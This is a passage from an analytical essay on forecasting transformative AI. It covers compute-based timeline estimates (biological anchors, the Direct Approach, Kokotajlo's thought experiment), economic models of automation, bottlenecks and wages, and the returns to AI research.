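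| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from weeks or years at a time | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Only the lifetime anchor has a median below 10^30, and Cotra trusted it least, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

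The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. For these:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of samples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The effective horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. For predicting text, one token is enough, or about a quarter of a subjective second. For running a company, it might take months.

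Rough middle values show where 10^30 falls. Cotra put the brain at 10^15 FLOP per second and added a factor of ten because neural networks are probably less efficient, giving 10^16. Her 80% interval for the number of parameters ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18, with a middle (on a logarithmic scale) of about 5 × 10^14. In Finnveden's replica of her model, a trillion-parameter network needs about 1.6 × 10^11 samples, and this number grows with the 0.8 power of the parameter count:

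samples = 1.6 × 10^11 × 500^0.8 ≈ 2.3 × 10^13

training compute ≈ 10^16 × 2.3 × 10^13 × horizon = 2.3 × 10^29 × horizon in seconds

On these values, 10^30 FLOP is enough for a horizon of about four seconds, near the bottom of the short range. Chinchilla then showed that large networks need much more data than Cotra had assumed. This finding brought high test scores closer, but when Finnveden put the new data requirements into the replica, the median compute needed to train the brain-sized networks rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

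Better methods could close much of the gap. At the threefold yearly gain discussed earlier, 10^30 FLOP in 2031 would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^35 FLOP in 2020, which is above the original medians for all but the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Cotra, however, assumed that better methods could eventually cut the requirement by at most two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon anchor and three for the medium-horizon one. Under those limits, 10^30 FLOP would eventually be just about enough for the short-horizon anchor but never for the medium-horizon one.

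In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She moved her median from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she lowered her bar for what would be transformative, thought training over short horizons was more likely to be enough, and found progress surprisingly fast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that none of the roughly five changes she listed was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

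Cotra's largest error was in how fast she expected AI methods to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with what happened, using John Crox's review of similar forecasts. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed methods would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 200%. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to a fivefold gain, and 200% to a 729-fold one. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, and had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later forecasting model built on Cotra's, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

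Correcting the rate does not settle what the requirement was in 2020. Cotra judged how far 2020's algorithms fell short of the brain using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who objects that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are little evidence about algorithms in any particular year. This seems right, and it means that the medians in the table could all be wrong by a large factor in the same direction.

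### How long a model can pass for human

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's Direct Approach (2023) makes its estimate without comparing models to the brain. It assumes that if nobody can distinguish a model's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as the mathematicians. The estimate therefore depends on how much text a judge has to read before spotting the difference.

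A model's loss has an unavoidable part, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly, and an avoidable part, which shrinks as the model improves. The Chinchilla experiments give a formula for the avoidable part:

avoidable loss per token = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

To decide whether a person or the model wrote a text, an ideal judge compares how likely each token would be in either case. Each token of human text raises the natural logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it by an average equal to the avoidable loss. Moving from even odds to 99:1 requires a total increase of ln 99 = 4.6, so the judge needs 4.6 / (avoidable loss) tokens. For the 91-trillion-parameter model, the avoidable loss is about 0.029, so the judge needs about 160 tokens, or a long paragraph.

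Human judges are much worse than this, so the method multiplies the number of tokens by a "slowdown". Suppose the model has to pass as human for a whole scientific paper of 10,000 tokens:

| Judge | Compute needed, 2022 methods |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal | about 2 × 10^42 FLOP |
| 10 times slower | about 3 × 10^35 FLOP |
| 64 times slower | 10^30 FLOP |
| 100 times slower | about 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

A tenfold change in the slowdown changes the answer by about seven orders of magnitude, so the method depends heavily on a number that is hard to estimate. Choosing a slower judge also weakens the argument, because a judge who misses subtle mistakes may pass a model that makes them.

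Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, also suggests adding about two orders of magnitude to the estimate because scientific reasoning is more complex than ordinary web text. He concludes that, with 2022 methods and less than about 10^35 FLOP, a model could probably write text that passes as human for longer than an average scientific manuscript. He treats this as a soft upper bound because a model can be useful without reproducing every habit of human writers, and developers may find ways to make it competent that need less compute than imitation.

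His own estimate is therefore lower. In 2023 he centred it on 10^32 FLOP with that year's methods, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the chance that 10^30 is enough is:

z = (30 − 32) / 3 = −0.67, and the share of a normal distribution below −0.67 is 25%

The answer changes a great deal with the base year. If methods improve threefold a year:

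| Methods used for the 10^30 FLOP run | Equivalent with 2023 methods | Chance that it is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 4 × 10^28 | 13% |
| 2023 | 10^30 | 25% |
| 2031 | 7 × 10^33 | 73% |

These chances should now be slightly lower. Grok 4's training run comes to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023 terms, and world output did not grow by 30% in the following year. Ruling out training runs up to that size reduces the 25% to about 19%. Barnett also assumed that regulation, war or a depression would not interfere, and his threshold depends on what happens to the economy as well as on what the model can do.

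### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo's thought experiment, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), allows projects of about 10^35 FLOP but no ideas newer than 2020. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude.) It describes five things researchers might build:

- OmegaStar, a huge game-playing network trained on a vast library of video games as well as text.
- Amp(GPT-7), a giant language model whose many calls work together like an office.
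- Crystal Nights, in which intelligent creatures evolve in a simulated world.
- Skunkworks, which designs machines by simulating and testing enormous numbers of candidates.
- Neuromorph, a simulation of a scanned brain, with machine learning filling in what the scan missed.

Kokotajlo estimated a 90% chance that something on this scale would be transformative. Cotra's weighting of her biological anchors implies only about a 50% chance that even 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

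The 90% estimate rests mostly on having five quite different chances to succeed, only one of which is a GPT-style model, and the experiment provides little direct evidence about 10^30 FLOP. A crude estimate for 10^30 comes from spreading the 90% evenly over the 11.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 10^35. Since 10^30 is 6.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, this gives 6.5 / 11.5 × 90%, or about 50%. The even spread is only a guess, but anyone who accepts the 90% and wants a much lower figure for 10^30 has to explain why most of the chance lies between 10^30 and 10^35.

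With 2031 methods, a run of 10^30 FLOP would be roughly the size of the projects that Kokotajlo imagined. With 2020 methods, 10^30 FLOP would probably not have been enough, though the chance that it would have been was too large to ignore. It is more likely than not to be enough with 2031 methods, if the gains from better methods apply to doing work as well as to predicting text.

### From text predictor to worker

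Given the first lines of a bug report, a model that only predicts text may write the rest of the report instead of fixing the bug. Kokotajlo's office was an attempt to get such a model to do tasks without changing how it learned. Some calls to the model divide up a job, and others do the parts, check the results, send back the bad ones and combine the rest. A call retains nothing after it finishes, so written notes serve as the office's memory.

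This arrangement can handle a job too long for any single call. But it can't compensate for a model that is bad at every role, and a mistake in the first list of tasks spreads to everything below it.

Developers have since trained models to do the work itself. When an agent has to fix a bug, for example, the model writes a command, such as one to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input text, and the model then writes the next command. This continues until the model writes that the job is finished. During reinforcement learning, a program then tests the edited code, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. This teaches the model to look for information, try again after a failure and check its work, even if nobody showed it how.

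Reinforcement learning also takes more compute when tasks are long. A model predicting text gets a correction at every token, but an agent may write 100,000 tokens and get back a single pass or fail. Developers reduce the compute needed by first teaching the model language and general knowledge through prediction, then using reinforcement learning to teach it how to apply them. The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning may be growing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) notes that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better base model than its predecessors, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from further prediction training compared with reinforcement learning.

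A model's usefulness also depends on the software around it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026) predicted that fairly simple changes to this software would make models significantly more useful than the versions then in wide use.

### Kokotajlo's four questions

Kokotajlo suggested asking what skills a system needs, what behaviour its training rewards, how large it is and how long its training lasts. For a 10^30 FLOP model, the answers are clearer today than they were in 2021.

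The skills a model needs depend on the route. To replace an office worker, a model has to keep track of a job for days, use ordinary software, notice its own mistakes and know when to ask for help. Speeding up AI research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running. To gain power, a system would need to understand its own situation and predict how people will react to it.

Some of these skills are much easier to reward in training than others. A program can check millions of times whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid, but nobody can run millions of attempts at managing a hospital for five years and score each one. A model may still learn something about managing hospitals from text and shorter tasks, but how well that learning transfers is uncertain. The difficulty of training on such long tasks seems a more serious obstacle than the amount of compute.

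Whether the model would be large enough is harder to judge. Its 91 trillion parameters are about half the number of synapses in the brain (roughly 200 trillion) and about a fifth of Cotra's middle value of 5 × 10^14 parameters. Training a model of that middle size at the Chinchilla ratio would take 120 × (5 × 10^14)², or 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which is 30 times the 10^30 FLOP assumed here. But Cotra's interval began at 3 × 10^11 parameters, about the size of GPT-3, so 91 trillion could be more than enough.

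A person reading one token every quarter of a second would need about 14 million years to read the model's 1.8 quadrillion training tokens. The model would get less practice at long tasks. Suppose half of the compute goes into reinforcement learning on a model of 65 trillion parameters. Writing a token and then training on it takes about eight FLOP per parameter, so this half is enough for about 10^15 tokens. If each attempt uses a million tokens, the model gets almost a billion attempts. That is ample for tasks that take a person a few hours or days, as long as developers can find enough varied tasks and score them properly.

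### Whether test scores measure reliable work

These estimates are useful only if high scores translate into dependable work, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A model can score well by exploiting statistical quirks in a test that don't appear in real jobs. "Human-level" may also be a low bar, since people who label test questions in a hurry often disagree. Even a perfect score leaves much of a job untested. A journalist, for instance, writes articles but also decides what is news, earns the trust of sources and answers for mistakes.

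Finnveden had partly anticipated this. He would not have been impressed by a model trained specifically for one benchmark, but thought it would mean much more if a single model did well on nearly all the benchmarks after seeing only a few examples of each. He also argued that test questions are unusually hard, so 90% on a benchmark might correspond to 99% on ordinary requests.

Even 99% accuracy on each step may not be enough for long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model with that accuracy finishes only 0.99^100, or 37%, of its jobs. Catching and correcting nine out of ten mistakes raises this to about 90%. So scores on single questions may greatly understate the usefulness of an agent that can check its work, and greatly overstate that of one that can't. This also helps to explain why agents do best at software, where checking often takes little effort.

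The objection is therefore a strong reason not to use Finnveden's curves to forecast the automation of whole jobs. It casts less doubt on the idea that performance improves with scale, which researchers can test on longer and more realistic tasks.

### What later models have confirmed and broken

The assumption that abilities would improve smoothly with compute has held up well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had argued that some new approach would make Cotra's calculations obsolete. According to Astral Codex Ten, nothing so drastic had happened by early 2026. The closest was the 2024 move to models that use far more compute while answering. None of the original estimates allowed for this, and it weakens the link between training compute and ability because the same model can do better by working for longer.

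Finnveden's assumption that coding would improve in step with other language skills has held up less well. By 2026 models could often complete enormous software projects when the result was easy to check, but they were much less dependable when it wasn't. Scores averaged over many subjects don't show this unevenness, which greatly affects which route becomes possible first.

Cotra's treatment of long horizons also looks too pessimistic, at least for software. By early 2026, models were completing tasks that take people hours, and were approaching tasks that take a full day. The middle values above imply that training with an eight-hour horizon would take about 7 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, but Grok 4's training run was equivalent to only about 10^29. The comparison is loose, because the length of a task differs from the effective horizon in training, and these models do not match people's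 general abilities. But they seem to have learned to do long tasks largely from short-horizon training, using less compute than Cotra's formula implies.

Models may be able to complete long tasks before one is trained with 10^30 FLOP. In 2025 Redwood Research extrapolated the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability, which was then doubling about every 170 days. On that trend, models would complete month-long tasks around 2029, at least two years before a 10^30 FLOP run seems likely. Redwood Research was not confident in projecting so far ahead. Growth in compute may slow towards the end of that period, or task length may start to grow faster than the trend.

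## Economic models of automating labour

AI that could do most paid work would make the economy larger, but might not permanently speed up its growth. Output might jump once, as AI took over existing jobs, and then go back to growing at 2% or 3% a year. Economists disagree about whether growth would speed up, mostly because they disagree about how long some tasks will still need people.

### Why growth itself could speed up

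An economy can add machines faster than it can add workers. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine helps less than the one before. For example, a farmer gains a lot from a first tractor but little from a fifth. Investment alone therefore can't keep an economy growing. Rich countries have kept growing because technology makes each worker about 2% more productive every year.

AI that can replace workers removes this limit, because factories can make the chips that run it. The new workers produce goods, and part of the income from those goods pays for more chips. Trammell and Korinek show this with an extreme case in which machines can do anything people can:

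output = A × (number of machines) + B × (number of people)

Here A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and the owners reinvest everything, the number of machines grows by 50% a year, even if nobody invents anything. If inventions raise A, the growth rate rises too.

More workers can also mean more researchers. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so doubling the number of workers, machines and researchers should more than double output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find in the US, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling all three then multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. That leaves 25% more to invest per machine, so the next doubling takes only 80% as long.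 If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes eight and the third takes 6.4.

The same mechanism may explain why growth sped up over most of history. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. This feedback loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and AI workers could restore it.

Land and energy would eventually constrain growth, though perhaps not soon. Trammell and Korinek model an economy where land accounts for 5% of output and machines can do all the work. Its long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, so progress of 1% a year gives growth of 20% a year. They also find that automating production is enough to speed up growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone may not be.

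### What an artificial worker would cost

The simple case in Barnett's framework for Epoch AI assumes that software becomes as useful as the human brain for the same amount of computation, that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP. A year of computing equivalent to one brain then costs about $79,000. If people invest about 45% of all output in new computing hardware, the economy grows by more than 30% a year, even without new ideas. The case leaves out robots, land, electricity supply and the time it takes to build chip factories.

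Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation, which also includes ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. Rearranged, their condition for explosive growth becomes:

growth = 30% × saving rate × ($150,000 / cost of building one AI worker)^0.7

The saving rate is the share of output that people invest, the exponent is labour's share of production, and the $150,000 reflects the size of the US workforce and capital stock. At an estimated cost of about $15,000 per brain-equivalent worker, a saving rate of 20% would be enough for explosive growth.

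That cost looks too low. By their own figures, a chip that costs $60,000, including three years of electricity, does the work of 1.6 brains, or $37,500 per worker. The cost is similar for Colossus 2, the $35.8 billion data centre described earlier, which could run about 880,000 brain-equivalents at 40% of its rated speed, or roughly $41,000 each. The required saving rate is then about 40%, which is high but has precedents in East Asia.

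The world saves about 27% of its output, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI and the economy affect each other. The table uses that savings rate, and its last column also allows for depreciation at GATE's default rates of 30% a year for computing hardware and 6.5% for other capital.

| AI worker | Cost to build | Growth if nothing wears out | Growth with wear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
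| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | $15,000 | 41% | 19% |
| Brain-equivalent, 2026 hardware | $41,000 | 20% | 1% |
| Copy of the 10^30 FLOP model, 2026 hardware | $74,000 | 13% | Below zero |
| The same copy, 2031 hardware | $16,500 | 38% | 17% |
| The same copy at 100 tokens a second, 2031 hardware | $165,000 | 8% | Below zero |

The copies run the 91-trillion-parameter version at 10 tokens a second unless the table gives another speed. A rate below zero means the AI workers would not produce enough to pay for their own replacements, so employers would mostly keep hiring people.

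These figures assume that chip prices stay fixed. If chips kept getting cheaper, growth would speed up year after year. The result depends most on how much computing it takes to match one worker, which is also one of the least certain numbers. Every row also assumes that a copy can do all of an average worker's job, including any physical part.

### Bottleneck tasks

If AI can instead do only some tasks, the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is below one, every task is essential. If it is one or more, an unlimited supply of a single task can make total output unlimited.

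At an elasticity of 0.5 the arithmetic is simple. If all tasks matter equally and people start by doing one unit of each:

output = 1 / (average of 1 / amount of each task)

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey in stages of equal length. A traveller who could cross half the route instantly would still need half the original time, because the other half would take as long as before.

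Now let AI make a share s of the tasks free, meaning that there is as much of them as anyone could want. Those tasks drop out of the average, because 1 divided by an unlimited amount is zero. If the displaced workers do nothing else, the remaining tasks continue as before:

output = 1 / (1 − s)

If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1 / (1 − s) times as much labour, and:

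output = 1 / (1 − s)²

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Longest transition with 30% average growth, if workers move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 18 years |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 35 years |

These are large gains, but each happens only once. Once half the tasks are free, they can't get any cheaper, so output grows only as fast as people get better at the other half. A hundredfold rise over 18 years would transform the economy, but growth could still fall back to 1% a year afterwards.

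Growth stays high only if AI keeps automating more of the remaining tasks. Each additional task automated then raises output more than the one before. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, going from 50% to 51% of tasks automated raises output by 4%, going from 90% to 91% raises it by 23%, and going from 98% to 99% quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore argue that if full automation is possible, even slow, steady progress towards it would probably end in explosive growth.

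The elasticity matters enormously. In general, the gain is 1 / (1 − s) raised to the power σ / (1 − σ) if workers stay put and 1 / (1 − σ) if they move, where σ is the elasticity. For 90% of tasks:

| Elasticity | Workers stay put | Workers move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They cite a review of many studies, in which the mean estimate is 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. All of these estimates measure substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between tasks must be harder, because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines.

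They also point to the history of computers. The share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because although people bought far more computing, its price fell even faster. This is what an elasticity below one predicts, and it is good evidence that making one input very cheap does not make everything else abundant. It is weaker evidence about AI that can move into new tasks, because the computers of 2000 could do only a limited range of work.

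The worked example overstates the gain in output by assuming that AI makes tasks free. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI supplies only nine times the existing labour on each task, complete automation can raise output at most tenfold. The compute used for a 10^30 FLOP training run could run 17 million copies of the AI for a year, which would add less than 0.5% to the world's 3.6 billion workers. Unless each copy does the work of many people, the large multiples in the tables require far more hardware than the developer would have at the start.

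### How quickly the last tasks fall

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published an influential early model of AI and bottlenecks. As Charles Jones and Tonetti describe it, machines and people have fixed abilities at each task, and machines take over more tasks on a schedule the modeller chooses. In the model, growth can stay ordinary even when machines do nearly everything, because spending shifts to the tasks people still do. Growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

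The lowest forecasts cover only a decade and include only the savings on work that AI can take over in that time. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over by the average cost saving on them. If those tasks made up 5% of the economy and AI cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75% (0.05 × 0.15) over the decade. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points.

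For comparison, the steam engine raised annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points for 20 years and then by 0.38 points for another 20, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Acemoglu predicted a much smaller effect from AI than this, while his critics predicted a larger one.

Multiplying the automated tasks' share of the economy by the cost saving gives a good estimate of the output gain when changes are small. For AI that automates half the economy and cuts costs there by 90%, this method gives a gain of 45%, but in the worked model, with workers free to move, output rises to 2.3 times its original level. The method also leaves out new inventions. It may be sensible for early chatbots, but it is of little use for estimating the effect of a 10^30 FLOP model.

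Another group of models ties automation to training compute. In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ordered tasks by the computation they require, so that AI takes over harder tasks as compute grows. Jones and Tonetti list it among several papers showing how growth could become explosive. In a model of this kind, AI eventually does every task if the hardest one needs a finite amount of compute, but some bottleneck remains if there is always a harder task.

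GATE also links training compute to automation, and it adds investment. Spending on chips and research makes larger training runs possible, those runs automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further spending. The model's default settings assume that AI could already do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. AI starts to automate more tasks only when training compute passes the equivalent of about 10^30.5 FLOP with 2025 methods, and it can do all tasks at 10^36.5. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points.

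On those settings, 10^30 raw FLOP with 2025 methods falls just short of automating anything new. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same run in 2031 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^32 FLOP with 2025 methods and can automate 45% of tasks. In GATE, a model can also attempt harder tasks by using more compute while it works. At the default limit, which multiplies that compute by 100,000, the share rises to about 83%, though automating many of those tasks would cost too much to be worthwhile.

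These defaults look too cautious. Even with that extra compute, they imply that 2026 models can do no more tasks than early 2025 models, which is hard to reconcile with the very large software projects that models now complete. The figure for full automation comes from Cotra's biological anchors, which she measured using 2020 methods, so GATE probably sets it too high. GATE also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which its developers say may make its growth forecasts too conservative. On the other hand, it ignores shortages of training data.

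Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation in their model on historical data. They estimate that productivity on automated tasks has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity on other tasks. If US firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. They then project this process forward, with automation also speeding up the search for ideas.

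If AI continues the past trend, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5%, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

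Their historical estimates are shaky, because they asked ChatGPT for the share of tasks automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The past may also be a poor guide to AI that learns new tasks from more training, without engineers designing a machine for each one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes roughly this objection, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

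Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that the large gains from AI will come late, because growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts this argument for the medium term, though it agrees that AI's abilities will keep growing rapidly.

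Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They considered regulation, scarce resources, slow automation and AI that people can't trust, and judged each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Several of these obstacles work like technical bottlenecks. If the law requires a human doctor to approve every treatment, for example, that approval remains a human task however good the AI is.

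### If AI can do only remote work

A GPT-style system runs on a computer, so it could plausibly do all remote work before robots can do much physical work. According to Epoch AI, people could do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely remotely, and these jobs account for a larger share of output than of employment. If 40% of tasks became free, output in the worked model would rise to 1.7 times its original level if the displaced workers did not move to the remaining tasks, and to 2.8 times if they did. Over ten years, that is growth of about 5% or 11% a year.

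Jones and Tonetti estimate a smaller gain. They assume that people are paid a third of GDP for cognitive work and that AI makes all of it free, while everything else stays the same. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between cognitive work and everything else, at which output rises by only 18%. It rises by 50% at 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. Inference Magazine expects automated cognitive work to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

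The higher figures depend on former office workers becoming electricians, carers and builders. Many would need years of training, and some would never switch. GATE's users can assume only that displaced workers change jobs instantly or that they never work again, and the real outcome must lie between the two.

Automating remote work alone therefore seems unlikely to produce decades of explosive growth, although it could produce the fastest decade any rich country has had. Sustaining explosive growth for longer would require AI to design and run machines that can do the physical work, though they wouldn't have to replace every worker. In one case that Trammell and Korinek discuss, robots build more robots, along with mines, power stations and factories, while people remain essential for consumer services. The stock of machines can then grow very fast, but consumption grows more slowly if machines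 are poor substitutes for people in those services.

Robots would also raise the cost of an artificial worker. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. Adding that to the $16,500 of computing in the earlier table cuts growth from 38% to about 10%, even if nothing wears out. The price would probably fall as factories made more robots, but robots would have to become several times cheaper before an economy of robot workers could grow explosively.

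### What would happen to wages

While bottlenecks remain, people who can do the remaining tasks could become very well paid. In the worked model, when half the tasks are automated, people doing the other half each earn four times as much as before. This wage is the same whether or not the displaced workers move into those tasks, but half the workforce earns nothing if they don't. When 90% of tasks are automated, the remaining workers each earn 100 times as much as before.

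Such wages would give employers a strong incentive to automate the last tasks. Trammell and Korinek argue that as long as people can build machines to do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying.

The effect on wages is then less clear, because output rises while workers' share of it falls towards zero. If output rises a hundredfold and the labour share falls from 60% to 1%, the average wage goes up by two-thirds, but if the share falls to 0.3%, the wage halves. Trammell and Korinek find that wages rise quickly if people and machines are close but imperfect substitutes, since people still gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. If the two are perfect substitutes, wages grow slowly or not at all.

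Wages can also fall when robots become very productive, because owners may invest in robots instead of the tools and buildings that make people productive. If those tools and buildings account for a third of output in the firms that still employ people, wages rise only when productivity in those firms grows at more than half the rate of robot productivity.

If a machine can do exactly the same job as a person, employers have no reason to pay the person more than the machine costs. A copy that costs $16,500 and lasts three years costs $5,500 a year plus electricity, far below a typical wage in a rich country. People might still earn more where customers want a human, as in childcare, sport, the arts or religious services. Everyone else would need another income, such as a share of the profits from the machines.

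### Where optimists and sceptics could test their disagreement

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. One measurable part of this is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3 and GATE sets at about 0.6 by default. If AI did 90% of tasks at no cost and workers could move to the rest, output would rise 27-fold at 0.3 and about 350-fold at GATE's default. A fall in AI services' share of total spending as their price fell, as happened with computers, would favour the sceptics.

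The speed of automation may be easier to observe. Jones and Tonetti estimate that each year US businesses have automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did, and that the computer industry has automated 4.2%. If workers move to the remaining tasks and automated tasks cost nothing, growth of 30% a year requires automating about 12% of the remaining tasks each year when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and 17% when it is 0.3. That is roughly seven to ten times the historical pace for US businesses, and it would have to continue into the hardest tasks. Counting tasks this way is difficult, but researchers could track which parts of a fixed set of jobs still need a person, weighting each part by what employers pay for it.

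Costs and investment would be even easier to track. The relevant cost is that of producing one worker's full output, including computing, robots and human supervision. Once this falls to around $15,000 per worker, ordinary saving rates could support growth of nearly 20%, even after depreciation. Above roughly $45,000, the output of AI workers would not fund their replacement at the world's present saving rate. Some of the investment would have to go into chip factories, which take about two years to build, so a self-sustaining boom should appear in construction well before it appears in output.

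## Models of AI speeding up AI research

An economy of AI workers can grow only as fast as factories can build the chips to run them. AI research might speed up sooner, because better software gets more work out of existing chips. Models do research that makes the software more efficient, and the same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which can improve the software further.

Each round also uses up some of the easiest ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers could do only once. Progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

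### Returns to research

Economists describe this race with one number, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

To double efficiency, total effort to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. On fixed hardware, each doubling also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers do twice as much research per month:

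time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1 the two effects cancel, and efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace. At r = 1.2 each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.89 of the time. At r = 0.7 it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the totals soon diverge:

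| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 10 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| 1 million times (20 doublings) | 91 years | 20 months | 8 months |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine months. No real system could do that, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, see no good reason to think those limits lie only just above human ability. They also note that progress could be fast for a while even if it is slowing. Their rough guess is that the 30-fold gain in the first year at r = 0.7 is similar to the present yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined.

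The formula assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Duplication slows the acceleration but doesn't change the threshold. If a workforce twice as large produced only 41% more each month, then at r = 1.2 each doubling would take 94% as long as the one before.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet measured r for a workforce of AI researchers, so the estimates come from data on human researchers. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson estimate r for algorithms in general using a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise taking that figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

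Researchers at Epoch AI have made more careful estimates for particular fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers, while Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% or 95% interval | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Tadepalli |
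| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Game-playing systems' use of data | 1.6 | | Eth and Davidson |
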